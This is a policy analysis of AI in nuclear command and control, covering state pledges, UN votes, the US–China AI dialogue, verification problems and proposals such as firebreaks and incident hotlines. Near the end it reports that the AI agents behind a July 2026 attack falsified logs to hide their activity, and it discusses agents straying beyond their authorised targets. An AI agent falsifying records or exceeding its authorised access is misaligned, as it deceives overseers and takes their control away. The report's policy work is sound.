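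India made two statements in 2026 that don't quite match. In February its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Those decisions could include raising the alert level or moving warheads. The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports a later speech at the UN by Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament. He endorsed the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He also conceded that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but offered no rule for the systems that inform the decision.

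Pakistan supports the principle of meaningful human control and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means the five recognised powers, so Pakistan may have been asking others to commit without fully committing itself. It did join the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The blueprint repeats the "informing and executing" language.

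Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so any pledge about controlling them would be awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This does not necessarily mean that software would launch the weapons, because officers with standing orders could carry out the same plan.

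The NPT conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, even after its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A common text might have drawn on the American, Russian and French reports of that year. The centre adds that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

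### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has taken up AI in nuclear command separately from military AI in general. Its resolutions don't bind states, but states vote on them in public. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a 2024 committee vote on a text asking governments for their views on military AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the 2025 voting results for two texts, one of them on nuclear command.

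| Text | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

In the nuclear text, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Mexico led the effort. Its foreign ministry feared that advanced AI could bring programming mistakes, cyber failures or autonomous behaviour into the management of nuclear weapons, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026).

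Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except China, India and Pakistan, voted against the resolution. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control over the critical steps, so they were probably not rejecting the whole idea. They may have objected because the resolution demands control over entire systems rather than just critical actions, and ties this demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Governments whose radars have filtered data automatically for decades might also worry about what "control" over every part of NC3 would require.

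The American position on military AI in general hardened between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the United States neither opposed the text nor abstained, but in 2025 it voted against a follow-up that did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which did not concern nuclear arms, met similar opposition in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the outcome, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

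### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The most active official channel is now between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, presents both governments' announcements. They nearly match, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council said "in" November.

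Neither announcement mentions nuclear weapons. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round, and that officials are preparing the next one as part of the two countries' trade talks. Both are economic officials, and a rule about nuclear command would need the agreement of the people who run nuclear forces.

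On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

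If that account is right, the new understanding covers much more than the Biden–Xi statement, because it also applies to conventional operations, possibly including an attack on a dual-use radar. But it requires less, since a commander who approves a target list without reading it is involved in the operation but hardly controls it. The word "major" also excludes smaller strikes, and the attacker might consider destroying one radar a small strike.

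The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent's claim about military operations therefore comes only from the American side.

The two governments set the next round for 27 November. Three days before that, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin, proposed that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on a source close to the negotiators, lists three likely topics: a common scale of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international framework. None of these is about nuclear command, although a reporting rule could cover an AI agent that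 strays into it.

By late November, the dialogue had produced an agreement to build a channel and a general principle that the two sides describe differently. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, the former US official who wants a person to make any initial decision to use nuclear weapons, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

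### What an inspector could check

New START inspectors could count physical objects. Each side declared its deployed missiles, bombers and warheads, and inspectors could pick a missile and count the covered objects on its front end. If they found five where the other side had declared four, both governments could discuss the discrepancy using the same count. Cheating also required physical work that satellites might observe.

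If two states agreed that no software may send a launch order without a person's approval, an inspector would first have to find the relevant computers. American nuclear command alone has an estimated 250 systems, and the inspected state could run a forbidden program on a computer it never declared.

An inspector would have to read the system's code to verify compliance, and few governments would allow that. A warning system's code reveals what its sensors tend to miss and how long it takes to confirm a launch, and a communications system's code reveals which routes a launch order can take. A rival could use either to jam, hack or evade the system, so an inspection meant to reassure both sides might weaken the inspected state's second-strike capability. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Perry World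 House cites. An agreement must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack.

Even an inspector with full access would learn only what was on the computer that day. A single setting may determine whether the software waits for an officer's approval or merely notifies him, and a technician can change it in seconds. As a partial remedy, engineers can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with a new one at the next visit. Matching hashes would show that the file was the same on both days, but not what had run in between or whether that computer was the one connected to the missiles.

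If the software includes a trained model, whose stored numbers people generally can't interpret, reading it may not help much anyway.

The hardest thing to observe is how much a leader relies on AI. Given the same software and rules, one president might question the assessment, telephone the other country's government and wait, while another might approve the recommended option in forty seconds. A log could record how quickly the second president decided, but not whether he had thought the matter through the week before. Even his staff might not know how much AI had shaped the advice if a language model had summarised the intelligence reports behind it.

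Perry World House is more hopeful about two other common objections. AI changes fast, but militaries absorb it slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Private companies build much of the technology, so some of its testing standards are already public and are easier to write into an agreement than the details of a secret program. Both points help negotiators draft a rule, but not check whether the other side is following it.

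### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In its reply to the UN's 2024 request for views, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and technical qualities such as predictability and explainability. It argued that international law does not define these terms clearly.

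Governments that agree to keep meaningful human control over nuclear decisions could still disagree about what that requires. If a president can refuse a machine's recommendation but has no independent way to check it, one government might consider that control meaningful while another considers it nominal. Both could sign the same treaty in good faith and then accuse each other of breaking it.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University shares this worry, but he wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a common definition so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, The Straits Times reports. Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no more precise than the phrases Russia rejects, which suggests that its concerns go beyond wording.

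Negotiators could write a stricter definition. It might require a named official to approve the act, and require that this official have at least one source of information that bypasses the AI, have a minimum time to decide, and face no penalty for refusing. The minimum time would cause the most trouble. If the definition required even twenty minutes of deliberation, instead of the seven or so on Blair's timeline, the United States could hardly launch on warning. A government that wants to keep that option therefore has a reason to prefer a vague term, whatever it thinks of AI.

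### Six proposals compared

The proposals now in circulation differ in how much they would change and in how much of the result anyone could see.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | What outsiders could observe | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | Forbids launch orders without a person's approval | Tests of launch relays, but rarely what triggers them | Russia, if the ban covered Perimeter; North Korea |
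| Separation of warning from authorisation | Forbids alarms that release weapons or transfer authority | Alert levels and warhead storage, in part | States that want to launch on warning |
| Human approval for cyber operations against NC3 | Forbids AI from starting such attacks itself | An intrusion, but not who approved it | States that rely on automated cyber operations |
| Shared definition of control | Requires both sides to apply the same test | The text, and exercises if observers may attend | Russia, and states that prefer vague terms |
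| Incident hotline | Requires notice of certain incidents | Whether anyone answers | Few in principle, more in a crisis |
| Unilateral safety reviews | Requires a state to test its own systems | Any summary it publishes | States that disclose little about NC3 |

A ban on automated launch would be the easiest agreement to sign, because most governments say they don't want such a system. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, asks for a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. Perimeter would be an early test of any ban, because the drafters would have to decide whether a launch by an officer following a checklist in a bunker counts as having human approval. Monitoring would not show whether a person had made the decision. The Soviet relay test that American intelligence tracked in 1984, for example,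 would have looked the same whether a marshal or a sensor had started it.

Separating warning from authorisation would do more to prevent a mistaken launch, since no alarm could start a countdown by itself. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", blocks in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak is also software, so a rival could not easily confirm that it existed or worked. But states could reinforce the separation in ways that rivals can partly observe by satellite, such as by storing warheads away from their launchers. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that calls on states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. Kimball likewise wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. The United States and Russia would be the hardest to persuade, because silo-based missiles that cannot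 launch quickly may not survive an attack.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang both address cyber operations. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command autonomously or to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and he adds protections for energy, finance and health care. Both rules restrict what AI may start, so a general could still order an attack on a nuclear warning network without violating them.

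The rule would also have to specify what the human approves. If an agent strays from its authorised target into a nuclear warning system, a person has approved the operation but not that step. Requiring approval for each target would solve this, but it would slow the agent down and remove much of the reason for using one. Automatic defences pose the same problem, because a program that strikes back at an intruder may act without waiting for human approval. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings and Fudan proposals, and The Straits Times reports that both are wary of measures that could slow their own technology.

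A hotline has made the most progress because it would not ban anything. Its designers still have to decide what counts as an incident and, in the words of the investor Stephen Wu in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, "who sits at each end". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably dedicated technical staff. He suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Sisson adds that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

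The United States has had trouble reaching China quickly before. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a balloon that the United States suspected of spying. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers avoid talking to Americans until their leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Leaders might have only minutes to respond if software appeared to be attacking a warning system.

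A call that gets through must also be believable. Jiang wants a government to be able to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government that had ordered the attack could say the same, so the message alone should barely change the victim's estimate of whether the attack was deliberate. The caller could make the message more credible by sharing technical details that help the victim find and remove the intruding software, which a deliberate attacker would not want to reveal. But the caller needs accurate details to share. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents responsible tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

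Unilateral safety reviews avoid most of these obstacles because no rival has to agree and no secrets have to leave the country. Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and security of American nuclear weapons and NC3 in the defence act for 2022, before language models had spread through government offices. In a review focused on AI, reviewers could feed false tracks to warning officers on an isolated system and measure how many the officers caught. They could also trace which intelligence assessments had drawn on a language model. Publishing a summary would reassure a rival only slightly, since the government would be assessing itself. The main benefit would be that the government could find its own errors before a crisis.

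### What an unverifiable pledge is worth

Many people suspect that a promise nobody can check restrains only the countries that honestly keep it. The strongest example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then built a very large secret weapons program. Open societies also find it harder to cheat in secret. American officials answer to Congress, auditors and the press, so Section 1638 could restrain the United States while a looser promise left a more secretive rival free. Trump has made a broader version of this argument, warning that wide restraints on AI could give China an advantage.

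A false pledge can also lead an attacker to take a risk that it would have avoided if the defender had promised nothing. The attacker may damage a radar, expecting a person on the other side to look at the damage and pause before doing anything drastic, when the defender has secretly automated its response.

Arms control without inspections has sometimes worked better than the Biological Weapons Convention suggests. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its withdrawals. Each leader had his own reasons for wanting the weapons withdrawn, so neither had much to gain by cheating.

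A pledge can also help people inside a government challenge new systems. An officer who objects to a contractor's proposal can cite the official policy, and a legislature can ask whether a new system complies. Perry World House argues that military AI has its effects mainly through organisations and their routines. A written policy affects both directly, whether or not a rival sees the result.

The easier it is for a state to lie about human control of its nuclear weapons, the less its promise should reassure a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has automated its launch system. If 95 percent of states without such a system would promise human control, and 80 percent of states with one would do the same because lying carries little risk, the promise lowers the rival's estimate only to about 17 percent. If lying were riskier, perhaps because a parliament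 or a defector might expose it, and only 30 percent of states with automated systems would make the promise, the estimate would fall to about 7 percent.

| | Estimate after a promise | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is cheap (80% of automated states promise) | 17% | 50% |
| Lying is risky (30% of automated states promise) | 7% | 78% |

The figures are invented, but a state that refuses a promise nearly every other state is willing to make still stands out. Russia and the United States gain little trust by repeating that humans will decide, but either would cause alarm by withdrawing the statement. A refusal is strong evidence of a state's plans only when the promise is plain. Britain and France rejected the UN text after making a similar commitment in their own words, so their votes are much weaker evidence.

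The temptation to cheat also depends on what an agreement covers. A state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea gains little from automated launch and risks starting a war by mistake, so it would probably keep a ban even without monitoring. The ban would therefore do little to change its behaviour. Governments have strong reasons to adopt software that filters warnings or drafts assessments, because it saves time every day and its errors may go unnoticed for years. They also have strong reasons to interpret any limits on it loosely, and outsiders are least able to check whether they comply with those limits.
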